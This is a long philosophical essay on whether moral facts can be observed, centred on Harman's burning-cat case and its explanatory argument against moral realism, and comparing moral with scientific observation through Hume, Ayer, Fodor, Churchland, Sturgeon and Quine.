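# Moral observation and the objection that moral facts cannot be observed

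## What would it be to observe that an act is wrong?

Moral observation is forming a moral opinion as a direct result of perceiving something, without conscious reasoning. People often report it, as when a parent says she saw that the referee was unfair. Philosophers disagree about whether such reports are ever true in the way that "I saw a cup on the table" is true. The observability objection is a family of arguments that they never are, based on the claim that moral facts cannot be observed or play no part in observation. The arguments are directed against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's opinion of them.

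The best-known case in this debate comes from Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). Someone rounds a corner and sees a group of youths pour gasoline over a cat and set it alight. Without weighing evidence or consulting a principle, she just sees, as most people would put it, that what they are doing is wrong. Harman accepts that way of talking, but he asks whether her reaction is due to the actual wrongness of the act or only reflects a moral "sense" that she has acquired, perhaps from her upbringing. He provisionally favors the second explanation, because her psychology seems to explain the judgment without any moral fact.

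In Harman's sense, a moral observation is any moral opinion that perception produces directly, whether the opinion is true or false. If a man raised to despise marriage between people of different races sees such a couple kiss and immediately thinks, "That's wrong," he has made a moral observation, though a mistaken one. Moral perception would also require awareness of the wrongness itself through the senses. Philosophers agree that moral observations occur, but they dispute whether any of them are also perceptions and whether they are evidence of anything beyond the observer's own mind.

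### What the onlooker's thought might amount to

For a moral realist, the onlooker's thought "That's wrong" is true, and it would stay true even if she, the youths and everyone else came to regard cat-burning as harmless fun. McNaughton (1988), in *Moral Vision*, describes moral properties as part of the furniture of the world, there whether or not anyone is sensitive to them. Some philosophers require less of a realist. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), counts anyone as a realist who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. He treats independence from human thought as a further commitment that only some accounts of realism include.

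Realism's rivals disagree with it on different points. An error theorist agrees that the onlooker's thought aims at truth, but holds that nothing in the world makes it true. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, compares this to an atheist's view of "God loves you". An expressivist holds that the thought expresses her horror and doesn't describe anything. A relativist holds that the thought can be true, but only relative to the standards of some person or group, so she may speak truly in condemning the act while the youths speak truly in shrugging it off. Joyce notes that someone could be both a relativist and a realist, by holding that different duties bind different castes simply because that is how the universe is. Relativism competes with realism only when the standards depend on what people think or feel.

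Realists also disagree about what kind of property wrongness is. Ethical naturalists take it to be a natural property, one that fits into the world as the sciences describe it. Some of them identify it with another property, such as causing needless suffering, while others think it is natural but irreducible. Non-naturalists hold that wrongness exists but is neither a natural property nor reducible to one. This disagreement matters for observation because if the wrongness of burning the cat is just the needless suffering, it is easy to explain how someone could observe it, since they can hear the cat screaming.

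Most parties to the debate accept supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Suppose a second gang does exactly what the first does, with the same motives and the same pain to the animal. If the first gang acts wrongly, so does the second. The non-moral features that make the act wrong, here the cat's agony and the youths' enjoyment of it, are its base properties. It is important to distinguish these from the wrongness, because everyone agrees that the onlooker can see the fire and hear the cat, and the dispute is about what else, if anything, she is aware of.

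The word we use partly determines how plausible it sounds that she sees something more. "Wrong" expresses a thin concept, which only evaluates, while "cruel" expresses a thick one, which seems to describe as well. To call the youths cruel is to condemn them and also to convey that they inflict suffering and do not mind. Many people who balk at talk of seeing wrongness find it natural to speak of seeing cruelty, perhaps because so much of cruelty is visible anyway.

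A further distinction concerns justification rather than truth. A belief is inferentially justified when its support comes at least partly from other beliefs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Moral Skepticism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) states the condition in terms of the believer's *ability* to infer the claim from something else she believes. Non-inferential justification needs no such support, and ordinary sight is the usual example. The onlooker draws no conscious inference, but her justification could still be inferential. Her instant judgment may depend for its justification on a long-held belief that tormenting animals for fun is wrong.

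### Hutcheson, Hume and Ayer

The idea that people perceive virtue and vice is much older than Harman's case. In *An Inquiry into the Original of our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Francis Hutcheson argued that human beings have a moral sense in addition to sight, hearing and the rest. By "sense" he meant any settled tendency of the mind to receive an idea from the presence of an object, independently of the will. Approval and condemnation fit that description, since a bribe may induce a man to cheat an orphan but cannot make him approve of doing so, just as a physician's advice cannot make a foul medicine taste pleasant. People also react quite differently to a blow from a neighbour than to an equal injury from a falling beam. Hutcheson concluded that they respond to the affection, or lack of it, behind the act. In the cat case that would be the youths' malice, with the flames as evidence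 of it.

Hutcheson also denied that custom or education could be the source of these responses, contrary to Harman's suggestion about upbringing. He argued that education can reveal new advantages or dangers in an act but could never have given anyone the idea that an act is odious regardless of advantage. This seems too quick, since the argument shows at most that training needs some natural response to work on, and ordinary sympathy or disgust might be enough.

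David Hume adopted the idea of a moral sense but drew a more deflating conclusion from it. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact that is its vice. The reader finds only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object," Hume writes. The reader can find it only by looking inward, where there is a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which were, according to the science of his day, perceptions in the mind and not qualities of things.

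Hume's passage on murder has become the standard text for the claim that nobody observes wrongness, but it supports that claim only indirectly. Hume is officially arguing against the view that *reason* discovers vice. His comparison of vice with colour is awkward for anyone who wants to deny moral perception, because people do see colours, whatever colours turn out to be. He also counts motives and passions among the things found in the murder, though they are not visible in the way that a knife is. If he can include malice, a reader can fairly ask why he leaves out cruelty.

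Two centuries later, the objection shifted from where wrongness is to how anyone could check for it. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), defended the principle that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience can in some way verify it. He rejected definitions of "wrong" in terms of pleasure or approval because a person can say without contradicting himself that some pleasant things are bad, or that some things generally approved of are not right. That left the theory that people grasp moral truths by a special intuition, but intuitions conflict, and no experiment or observation can decide between them. Ayer concluded that the word "wrong" adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence, not that moral facts are hidden. To tell a thief that he acted wrongly in stealing the money is to state that he stole it, in a tone of horror. Ayer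 held that moral judgments are unverifiable "for the same reason as a cry of pain", because neither makes a statement.

Few philosophers now accept the principle of verification, and without it, the lack of a test for a moral judgment does not show that the judgment states nothing. But the worry about tests does not depend on that principle. Harman grants that the onlooker's judgment is meaningful and could be true, and questions only whether her making it is evidence that it is true.

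### Four charges in one slogan

By now the slogan that nobody can observe moral facts covers at least four separate accusations.

- (a) Wrongness has no look. There is a way that flames look and a way that a grin looks, but no way that wrongness looks, sounds or feels.
- (b) Wrongness cannot act on the senses. Light from the burning fur reaches the onlooker's eye; the wrongness of burning it sends nothing.
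- (c) Wrongness is not needed to explain why anyone judges an act wrong. The scene plus the onlooker's sensibility already accounts for her verdict.
- (d) Moral observation only returns what the observer already believed. She brought the verdict round the corner with her.

Writers on both sides often switch between these four claims as if they were the same. Small changes to the cat case show that any one of them could be true while the other three are false.

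Suppose that naturalism is right and that the wrongness of the act is the needless suffering. The suffering causes the screams the onlooker hears, and no good explanation of her horror could leave it out. She might learn something on the spot, even if she had never thought about animals before. The charge about looks could still be correct, because wrongness might have no distinctive appearance beyond how the fire and the faces look.

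Now suppose instead that wrongness cannot act on the senses. It could still help to explain what we observe, for a reason Harman himself gives. Numbers have no effect on anyone's eyes either, yet physicists rely on mathematics to explain their observations, and he concludes that there is indirect observational evidence for mathematics. Wrongness might likewise help to explain why people of very different upbringings all condemn what the youths do. The scene could also still look wrong to the onlooker, just as a painted corridor looks deep although the canvas has no depth to affect the eye. And the verdict could still surprise her.

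The objection that wrongness is not needed to explain moral judgments does not depend on the objection that wrongness cannot be perceived. Even if wrongness had a look and acted on the senses, the onlooker might have absorbed a horror of cruelty so early and so thoroughly that the sight of the burning cat would have produced the same verdict by itself. If everyone is like her, wrongness is not needed to explain anyone's judgment. Her verdict may even contradict what she believes, if she has always maintained that animals do not matter.

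People might observe wrongness even if, as the objection goes, what they observe only reflects what they already believe. Suppose the people of a town already believe every moral truth. Nothing they see could teach them anything about right and wrong, yet wrongness might be visible to them and might be what prompts their judgments. Similarly, a man who is sure his keys are on the hook learns nothing by looking, but the keys still cause him to see them.

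Taken literally, this last charge is also the easiest to answer. Harman points out that a person's immediate moral opinions can conflict with the principles she consciously holds, and that she must then revise the principle or dismiss the observation as biased, as a scientist sometimes must. An onlooker who thought that animals do not matter, but finds herself appalled, is in that position. A defender of the charge can reply that what comes back to her is an unspoken sensibility rather than a stated belief. This claim is more defensible, but in making it the defender concedes that the onlooker has discovered something, though perhaps only about herself.

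### Three conclusions the objection might support

If one or more of the charges is true, the boldest conclusion to draw is that there are no moral facts, which Harman calls nihilism. He distinguishes an extreme form, on which nothing is ever wrong and morality is an illusion we should abandon, from a moderate form close to Ayer's view, on which moral judgments were never meant to describe anything. Nihilism would account for the failure of moral facts to explain observations, since what does not exist explains nothing. But Harman says that the extreme form does not follow automatically. The charges about looks and about the senses give it very little support, because numbers are also invisible and inert, and few people conclude from this that there are no facts about them, such as that seven is prime.

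A more modest conclusion is that moral facts may exist but nobody knows them. Joyce stresses that this is a different view, and that a realist can hold it, because if moral facts do not depend on human opinion, everyone could be mistaken about them. Sinnott-Armstrong further distinguishes having no moral knowledge from having no justified moral belief at all. On the second, harsher view, burning the cat may well be wrong, and the onlooker may be right to think so, but only by luck. The charge about explanation most naturally supports this view, because if she would have made the same judgment whether or not the act was wrong, her judgment looks like poor evidence that it was.

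A moral realist can also accept all of the charges and conclude only that moral knowledge comes from somewhere other than the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* contrasts moral sense theories like Hutcheson's with the intuitionism of W. D. Ross, who held that some moral propositions, such as that one has a duty to keep promises unless a stronger duty overrides it, are self-evident to anyone who properly understands them. Sayre-McCord reports that other realists take mathematics and logic as their model. On such a view, the onlooker sees that the youths are torturing a cat for fun but knows by some other means that torture for fun is wrong. This preserves moral realism and gives up only the idea that she literally saw the wrongness. But Ayer's question then returns in its original form, because two people who find opposite principles self-evident still need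 a way to settle who is right.

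## Do theory and concepts shape moral observation more than scientific observation?

If two people with opposite moral principles try to settle their disagreement by observation, as scientists often do, each may see only what their principles have prepared them to see. This counts against ethics in particular only if scientists do not have the same problem, and since the 1950s many philosophers have argued that they do. These philosophers call an observation theory-laden when it depends on the observer's concepts, beliefs or training, and they think every observation is theory-laden to some degree.

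An observation can depend on the observer in several ways. Suppose a radiologist and a visitor look at the same chest X-ray. The radiologist could not believe that it shows a tumor unless she had the concept of a tumor. Her training leads her to attend to a faint patch that the visitor overlooks. Her beliefs may also change her visual experience itself, so that the patch looks brighter to her than to him. Philosophers call this effect cognitive penetration. Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, separate theory's influence on perceptual judgment from its influence on perceptual experience. Almost everyone accepts that theory affects judgment, but whether it affects experience is still open.

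### Concepts and training

The idea that observation is theory-laden owes much to *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), by the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson. Fodor's *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) quotes Hanson's claim that a layman cannot see what a physicist sees. Hanson thought that a physicist looking at an X-ray tube sees it in terms of circuit theory, atomic physics and much else.

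Wilfrid Sellars had made a related point about simpler reports in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Someone who looks at a necktie and says "That's green" does not infer the color from anything. But he could not make the report without knowing other things, such as that colors can look different under a shop's lamps than in daylight. A parrot that squawks "green" at green things reports nothing, because it lacks this surrounding knowledge. So a report can be non-inferential and still depend on a network of concepts. Koons (2000), in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?*, quotes Sellars's view that obligation enters the causal order only as part of what someone thinks or feels. On that view, moral facts do not act on people as green neckties do.

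Churchland (1988) argues in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* that every judgment, including an observational one, presupposes a theory. He reasons that every judgment applies concepts, and that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of concepts connected by general beliefs. Any such network is a theory, at least about what kinds of things there are and how they are related.

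In *Ethics and observation*, Harman accepts all of this and applies it to the burning cat. To see that the youths are setting fire to a cat, the onlooker must know what gasoline is, what burning is, and that cats are living animals. Harman adds that the concept of burning would be empty without its connections to heat, smoke and destruction. Moral concepts likewise get their content from their place in a system of beliefs. He concludes that anyone who holds a moral view, even unconsciously, can in this sense perceive rightness and wrongness. Moral propositions, he says, do not differ here from other theoretical propositions. This is a large concession, since Harman makes the best-known argument against moral observation. It means that nobody can dismiss the onlooker's reaction just because she needed moral concepts to have it.

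The concession gives the moral realist little support, though. A seventeenth-century witch-finder had a concept of a witch that belonged to an elaborate theory, and he could judge on sight that someone was a witch. He made observations in Harman's sense, but there were no witches. If moral observation resembles scientific observation only in needing concepts, it resembles witch-finding in the same way, and the resemblance does not show that there are moral facts to observe.

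Training seems to help the realist more, because it can make people better at noticing what is there. McNaughton compares moral education with learning to listen to jazz. A newcomer hears a muddle of noise, but after working up from simpler tunes he hears patterns and harmonies, which McNaughton takes to have been in the music all along. His moral example is the prophet Nathan's rebuke of King David, who had sent Uriah to die in battle so that he could marry Uriah's wife. Nathan tells David about a rich man who spares his own flocks and takes a poor man's only lamb. When David becomes furious with the rich man, Nathan tells him that he is that man. David already knew every non-moral fact about what he had done, but on McNaughton's account he now understands his act as a mean injustice against someone who could not defend himself.

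Scientific training has similar effects. Churchland points out that most first-year physics students memorize Newton's laws without coming to see moving objects any differently. The few who do see a new pattern have practiced applying the laws in many situations. But training can also instill mistakes, and a trained observer may be unable to detect them by introspection. The man who was taught to despise marriage between people of different races also thinks he sees something that other people miss. To know whether what he sees is real, we need a check that does not depend on his training. Radiologists have such a check, because a surgeon can remove the suspicious patch and a pathologist can examine it.

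### Fodor and Churchland on the reach of theory

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that Hanson and his successors had greatly exaggerated the influence of theory on perception. His main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have small fins at their ends. The fins fold back along one line, as on a double-headed arrow, and splay outward on the other. The line with the splayed fins looks longer. Fodor gives the standard explanation that the visual system treats the fins as the edges of three-dimensional corners. It interprets the line with splayed fins as farther away and compensates by making it look longer.

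The illusion seems to show that background assumptions shape what we see, since the eye receives lines of equal length. But Fodor points out that the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know that they are equal. He infers that perception is inferential but "encapsulated", meaning that the visual system uses a limited stock of information, including some about how solid objects project onto flat surfaces, and has no access to most of what the person believes. Scientists with very different theories can therefore see the same things, provided that the theories they disagree about are not in that stock. Fodor thinks that beliefs about what one sees are less insulated, because people use roughly everything they know when they decide what to believe. This is why nobody who knows the illusion believes that the lines differ.

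Churchland replies that if evolution has built the same theory into every human visual system, people will agree about how things look, but their agreement will be "a universal dogmatism" and not neutrality. He also doubts that vision is encapsulated. When people wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down, the effect fades after about a week of normal activity, and they are briefly disoriented again when they take the lenses off. So practice can alter even very basic features of vision. Even if sensations were completely fixed, people could still learn to respond to them with quite different concepts, as a trained musician does when identifying a chord by ear.

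Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answers that adapting to the lenses probably uses the mechanism that recalibrates hand-eye coordination as children grow, and so gives no reason to think that learning physics could change how things look. He adds that the musician may have learned a new way to label what he hears without hearing anything new. Fodor also argues that the assumptions built into vision are irrelevant to almost every dispute scientists want to settle by observation, so a biased visual system can still be neutral between their theories. But he concedes that nobody knew how far long training could reshape perception.

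McCauley and Henrich (2006) used cultural differences in how strongly people experience the Müller-Lyer illusion to argue, against Fodor, that experience shapes the visual system over time. One popular explanation of those differences was that people who grow up among carpentered corners learn to see the illusion's fins as corners. Amir and Firestone (2025) dispute that explanation. According to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, part of their evidence is that the illusion also works with curved lines and with dots in place of lines, which don't look like corners. Their evidence also weakens one of Churchland's arguments, that Fodor chose a bad example because the illusion is itself a product of learning.

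If Fodor is right, wrongness is probably not observable in his strict sense. He bets that "red" will turn out to be an observational term and "proton" will not, and "wrong" presumably belongs with "proton". But physicists have plenty of evidence about protons, so there could still be evidence about wrongness. Moral opponents would also have some common ground if Fodor is right. A slaughterhouse worker and an animal rights campaigner would see the same animal struggle in the same way, and would disagree only in how they judged what they saw.

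Fodor's view also bears on the charge that wrongness has no look. He thinks that people directly hear which words are nouns, although nouns have no sound in common. They can do this because the system that processes speech has a built-in grammar. If humans had a similar built-in system for classifying acts, wrongness might count as observable by his standard even though it has no look. Fodor does not suggest that they do, and Churchland's reply would apply to such a system, since a moral code that everyone is born with could still be mistaken.

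If Churchland is right, a moral outlook might affect how an act looks as well as how people judge it. Moral education would then be more powerful but also more dangerous, because a corrupt upbringing could distort the experiences that people rely on to correct it. Scientists would face the same danger, so these effects do not show that moral observation is more theory-laden than scientific observation. Any important difference must lie in what people can do about theory-ladenness once they suspect it. Whether an experience shaped in this way can justify a belief is a further question.

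### Testing a principle on the patient in Room 306

Harman thinks that people can test ethical theories against their observations. He considers the principle that, given a choice between five people alive and one dead or five dead and one alive, you should always choose the first. Suppose that you are a doctor in an emergency room when six accident victims arrive. You can save the most badly injured only by neglecting the other five, who will then die. It seems right to save the five, and this judgment supports the principle.

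Now suppose five patients are dying because each needs a different organ, and a healthy man with the right tissue type is in Room 306 for routine tests. If you cut him up and distribute his organs, he will die and the five will live. The principle implies that you should do it. Almost everyone judges that you must not, and Harman treats this judgment as evidence against the principle.

This thought experiment compares the principle with a feeling about an imagined case. Harman replies that physicists also do thought experiments, comparing a hypothesis with their sense of what would happen, which they have acquired through long familiarity with current theory. Moral opinions about real events, like the onlooker's, can also be used to test a principle.

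Someone who trusts the verdict about Room 306 might restrict the principle to choices in which saving the five does not require killing anybody. A committed utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, might keep the principle and blame the verdict on squeamishness about surgery. The utilitarian could also argue that if hospitals killed healthy patients for their organs, people would stay away and many would die for lack of treatment. Perhaps, then, the principle implies that the doctor should operate only when it is combined with the assumption that the results would be exactly one death and five lives saved.

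### Sturgeon's use of Duhem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had noticed that a physical theory, too, usually predicts nothing by itself, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to human knowledge in general. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation together with his three laws of motion. Almost any movement is compatible with these laws, including the flight of a rocket. If we add that Venus and the sun are subject to no forces except their mutual attraction, and that both are in a vacuum, we can deduce that the motion of Venus will conform to Kepler's laws. If it doesn't, at least one of our assumptions is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

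Nicholas Sturgeon, who defends a naturalist form of moral realism, argued in 1984 that moral principles are no worse off. As Yasenchuk reports, he combines a utilitarian principle with a second moral claim:

- An act is wrong if and only if some other act open to the agent would have yielded more pleasure, net of pain.
- Deliberately killing a human being is always wrong.
- So whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, some other act open to the killer would have yielded more pleasure, net of pain.

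The conclusion contains no moral terms, and evidence about pleasure and pain can count against it. Suppose a police sniper kills a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, and nothing else would have stopped him. Then the conclusion is probably false, and so is at least one of the moral claims.

Jobe (1990) questioned whether this is a real test, arguing that the same procedure works for nonsense. Suppose that the Absolute smiles on anyone who is happy on a Sunday, and that anyone on whom the Absolute smiles will be happy the next day. It follows that people who are happy on Sunday will be happy on Monday. Finding someone who was happy on Sunday but miserable on Monday would show that the two claims are not both true, but it would not advance the study of the Absolute. Yasenchuk answers that the objection would count equally against tests in science. He says that no test can establish that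 a sentence is meaningful, and that if the sentences about the Absolute are nonsense, nothing follows from them.

Yasenchuk's own objection is better. An astronomer can check the assumptions about Venus with telescopes and spectrographs without taking any view about gravity. To blame the utilitarian principle for a failed prediction, we would similarly need to support the claim about killing without relying on the principle. A utilitarian who believes that only lost pleasure can make an act wrong cannot do this, because she can support the claim only by appealing to lost pleasure.

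She could reply that she was sure killing was wrong long before she had a theory. Yasenchuk responds that this conviction could then test the principle only if it had better support than the principle, although both come from careful reflection. But she can be surer of one thing than another without an independent source.

Most people are more confident that the man in Room 306 should be left alone than they are of any general principle about numbers of lives, and that is enough for the case to count against the principle. Sturgeon's example is weaker because few people are as sure that killing is *always* wrong. In the sniper case, many would give up that claim and keep the utilitarian principle.

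Another moral realist, David Brink, offers a test that avoids the problem. If good people keep their promises even at great personal cost, and we know from Zenobia's other actions that she is good, we can predict that she will keep a costly promise to a friend. Yasenchuk grants that our evidence of Zenobia's goodness may be independent of the principle. But he argues that her keeping the promise supports the principle only if her goodness is part of the best explanation of why she kept it, and a strict religious upbringing might explain it just as well. This is Harman's doubt about the onlooker, applied to Zenobia's conduct instead of to someone's judgment of it.

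### Quine's charge that ethics is infirm

Quine thought that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, not one at a time, which seems to leave room for moral principles. But in *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), he complained of the "methodological infirmity" of ethics. He said that scientists can test a prediction against events that happen independently of their theory. We can also observe a moral act, but we can judge whether it is right "only by our moral standards themselves".

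*Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) traces the debate that followed. Morton White, a colleague of Quine's at Harvard, argued that moral feelings can play the part in ethics that sensations play in science. In his example, a woman who has had an abortion believes that taking a human life is wrong and that every living fetus is a human being. These beliefs imply that she has done something wrong, but she does not feel that she has. White says that she may respond by revising the moral principle, or even the descriptive claim about fetuses. Similarly, a chemist whose litmus paper turns green when it should have turned red can choose which of several beliefs to give up.

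Quine replied by describing observation sentences, such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit". Nearly all competent speakers who receive the same stimulation in the same place will agree about these sentences, whatever else they believe. He then considered "That's outrageous", said of an act that everyone would condemn on sight, such as beating a disabled person. He thought that even this does not qualify as an observation sentence, because people also call many other acts outrageous based on information that some witnesses lack. *Quine on Ethics* (Tersman 1998) describes how this contrast with science led Quine to deny that moral judgments are true or false.

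White answered that being observational is a matter of degree, as Quine admitted, and that "That's green" can also depend on special information when a scientist says it after reading an instrument that measures wavelengths. Owen Flanagan thought Quine had chosen a poor example, because people agree much more about what is cruel than about what is outrageous. He suggested that a sentence condemning a man's cruelty in torturing a disabled person is about as observational as "That's a rabbit". Campbell objected that this sentence combines a report of torture with the verdict "That's cruel", which still depends on background beliefs that people may not share.

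Sinclair sides mostly with White and Flanagan. Quine later accepted that all observation sentences are theory-laden, so he could not exclude moral ones on that ground alone. His remaining standard was that a child should be able to get a good way toward mastering a highly observational sentence just by responding to the right stimulation. Sinclair thinks that "That's bad" meets this standard but that White's moral feelings do not, because they depend too heavily on other beliefs.

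Flanagan's example seems to me the stronger of the two.

Children learn early to say "That's bad", but they may be learning to recognize whatever their parents frown at, which varies from home to home. Cruelty, by contrast, involves visible suffering and visible indifference to it, so two children from very different homes could learn to recognize much the same acts as cruel. But their agreement about cruelty may then be mainly agreement about suffering and indifference, and a skeptic can accept that people observe those.

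### Instruments, predictions and trained observers

Quine's charge is more persuasive as a claim about the checks available to each field. Scientists have instruments, and a thermometer gives the same reading to people with opposite theories of heat. Instruments depend on theory too, and Fodor remarks that scientists stop treating a clock's readings as observations when they suspect it is broken. But they can usually test the clock without assuming the hypothesis they are using it to investigate. No instrument measures wrongness. We can use instruments to learn a great deal about the base properties of an act, for instance by measuring stress hormones in an animal that cannot describe its pain, and this sometimes changes people's moral views. But instruments cannot help two people who agree about the pain settle whether it matters.

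Scientific theories have also predicted things that nobody expected. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus. The prediction about Zenobia differs because anyone who knew her well could have made it without a moral theory. Held (1982) argues that experience can nevertheless test moral theories. People try to live by a moral theory and sometimes discover that they cannot accept what it requires of them. The discovery is real and may surprise them, but it consists of further moral judgments, and a critic who distrusts those judgments will not accept them as evidence.

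The most disputed of these differences is the level of agreement. Fodor finds it striking that scientists agree about so much when the evidence is always compatible with more than one theory. He thinks this is partly because they see the same results, including results that they did not want. Moral disagreements often continue after the parties have agreed on the non-moral facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, two people both believe that capital punishment does not deter crime, but one still supports it because he thinks that it fits certain crimes whatever its other effects.

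This example may not show much about observation. Disputes over capital punishment concern how much weight to give general considerations such as desert and mercy, and neither side claims that watching an execution settled the question. Physicists also disagree most about claims that are far from anything they can observe. People agree much more in their moral judgments of particular scenes, such as the burning cat. A fairer comparison would set the onlooker's verdict beside a physicist's reading of a dial, and the debate over capital punishment beside a debate over the origin of the universe.

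Disagreements about particular scenes are harder for the realist to explain. Suppose two people watch the same couple kiss, and one man immediately thinks it is wrong. McNaughton would say that he is insensitive, as some listeners are deaf to jazz, which is not the same as being irrational. McNaughton also warns realists that they may be the insensitive ones. This account coherently explains how people can disagree about something real, but it offers no way to identify the insensitive person that both could accept. Two radiologists who disagree about a patch on an X-ray can consult a pathologist's report that doesn't depend on either one's eye, whereas the two people who disagree about the kiss can appeal only to more moral judgments, including judgments about who has had a good upbringing.

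Wide agreement would not settle the question either. If nearly everyone recoils at seeing the cat burned, they may all be responding to the wrongness of the act, or they may share a human capacity for sympathy that would produce the same response whether or not the act was wrong. Churchland's remark about universal dogmatism applies to moral agreement at least as well as to visual agreement.

### When a bad theory seems to confirm itself

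Churchland imagines a community that believes heat is a fluid called caloric, which flows from bodies where its pressure is high to bodies where it is low. Its members learn this way of speaking as children. When they touch a hot kettle, they feel, without inferring it, that its caloric pressure is high. Their theory is false, but their everyday experience of hot and cold seems to confirm it. They even have illusions about caloric pressure. If one of them keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, a lukewarm bucket will then seem to have low caloric pressure to the first hand and high pressure to the second. A local philosopher might point out that the illusion persists even in people who understand it, and conclude that their perception of caloric is neutral between theories.

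Fodor objects that this community has the same experiences as we do but a false theory about them. That may be so, but its observational judgments are still false, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such judgments. The man who objects to the couple's kiss is in a similar position. Each such couple he sees strikes him as doing wrong, and if he counts these reactions as evidence, his principle will seem increasingly well confirmed.

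So a bad theory can produce confirming observations in either field, but the fields differ in how people find out that the theory is bad. Scientists once believed in caloric. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produces heat for as long as the friction continues, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid stored in the metal. His observation used the vocabulary of heat, but a believer in caloric could make it too, and it was evidence against the believer's own theory. Fodor describes the general method, in which people discover a bias in their perception by relying on theories whose evidence the bias does not affect.

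Moral reasoning sometimes works this way. David's desire for Bathsheba distorted his view of what he did to Uriah but not his view of a stranger who stole a lamb, and Nathan used the second judgment to correct the first. The man who objects to the kiss may likewise have reactions that his prejudice has not affected. He may be moved when he sees the couple nurse each other through an illness, or ashamed when he sees their child bullied. Yet he can restore consistency by suppressing these reactions instead of giving up his principle, and there is nothing like Rumford's cannon to keep producing the awkward result regardless of how he decides to feel about it.

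## What is Harman's argument that ethics is cut off from observation?

Harman argues that an act's wrongness never helps to explain why people judge it wrong. By contrast, Rumford's cannon grew hot whatever anyone believed about caloric, and its heat helps to explain why even his opponents had to report it. Harman accepts that scientific observation is as theory-laden as moral observation, and that people can test moral principles against their verdicts on cases like Room 306. But he thinks the two differ in what we must assume to explain why someone made the observation.

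### Inference to the best explanation

Harman's argument depends on a view about evidence that he had defended in the 1960s, when he gave inference to the best explanation its usual name. By his definition, which opens a chapter of *Inferring and Explaining*, we infer that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis. The astronomers who went looking for Neptune reasoned this way about the orbit of Uranus.

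Harman tries to weaken moral observations as evidence by offering another explanation of them. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) shows how another explanation can weaken evidence. Tim and Harry end their friendship after a terrible row, and later you hear that they were jogging together. You conclude that they have made up. This doesn't follow logically from what you know, but it explains the jogging better than anything else you can think of. Then you learn that they used to be business partners and still have money matters to settle. The jog is now much weaker evidence that they are friends, because you have another good explanation of it.

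Philosophers usually compare explanations by their simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, though these virtues are hard to define precisely. Bas van Fraassen also pointed out that the method can fail because the best explanation anyone has thought of may be only "the best of a bad lot", since nobody may have thought of the true one.

### The proton and the cat

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman compares the onlooker with a physicist testing a theory in a cloud chamber, a container of vapor in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail. The physicist sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." He has not seen the proton, and he could not have had the thought without knowing some physics. Harman still counts the thought as an observation, and as evidence for the theory, because the best explanation of it includes a proton. The proton caused the trail,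 light from the trail reached the physicist's eye, and his training led him to interpret the trail as a proton's.

Harman says the physicist's thought would not be evidence that there was a proton if his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without one. A physicist so eager to find protons that he saw one in every wisp of vapor might sometimes be right, but his reports would be evidence only about him.

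To explain the onlooker's judgment, we need to assume that the youths really are burning a cat, that she sees them do it, and something about her moral sensibility. But Harman sees no obvious reason to assume also that burning the cat really is wrong. Whether her judgment is true or false seems to him "completely irrelevant" to why she made it.

We can write out the two explanations as chains, in which each arrow means "helps to explain":

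- Physics: theory → proton → vapor trail → the physicist thinks "There goes a proton"
- Ethics: principle → wrongness of the act → (break) the onlooker thinks "That's wrong"

Harman allows that a moral principle, such as that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, may explain why burning the cat is wrong. He finds no way, however, for the act's wrongness to explain why the onlooker thinks it is wrong. Wrongness does not seem able to affect her senses directly. It might affect them indirectly, as the proton does by causing the vapor trail, if it helped to explain why the youths burned the cat. But they presumably did it for amusement, and would have found it just as amusing if it had not been wrong.

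Harman considers the possibility that the youths burn the cat just *because* it is wrong. He answers that their belief that it is wrong would then explain what they do. This seems correct, since a youth who wanted to do wrong and mistakenly believed that burning cats was wrong would burn one too.

The cat's suffering, together with the principle, explains why the act is wrong. The suffering and the onlooker's sensibility also explain why she thinks it is wrong. But Harman cannot find any way in which the wrongness itself helps to explain her thought.

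Harman's objection is that moral principles lack even an indirect connection with observation, not that wrongness is invisible. He notes that nobody can test some hypotheses about black holes directly, because no signal comes out of a black hole, but these hypotheses are still indirectly connected with observation.

### What we observe and our observing of it

The word "observation" has two meanings, which can hide where the explanation breaks down. The onlooker's observation may be *what she observes*, that the youths are acting wrongly, or *her observing it*, the event of her having that thought when she rounds the corner. A moral principle can help explain what she observes, since the act may be wrong because it causes unnecessary suffering, but it does not seem to help explain why the thought occurred to her.

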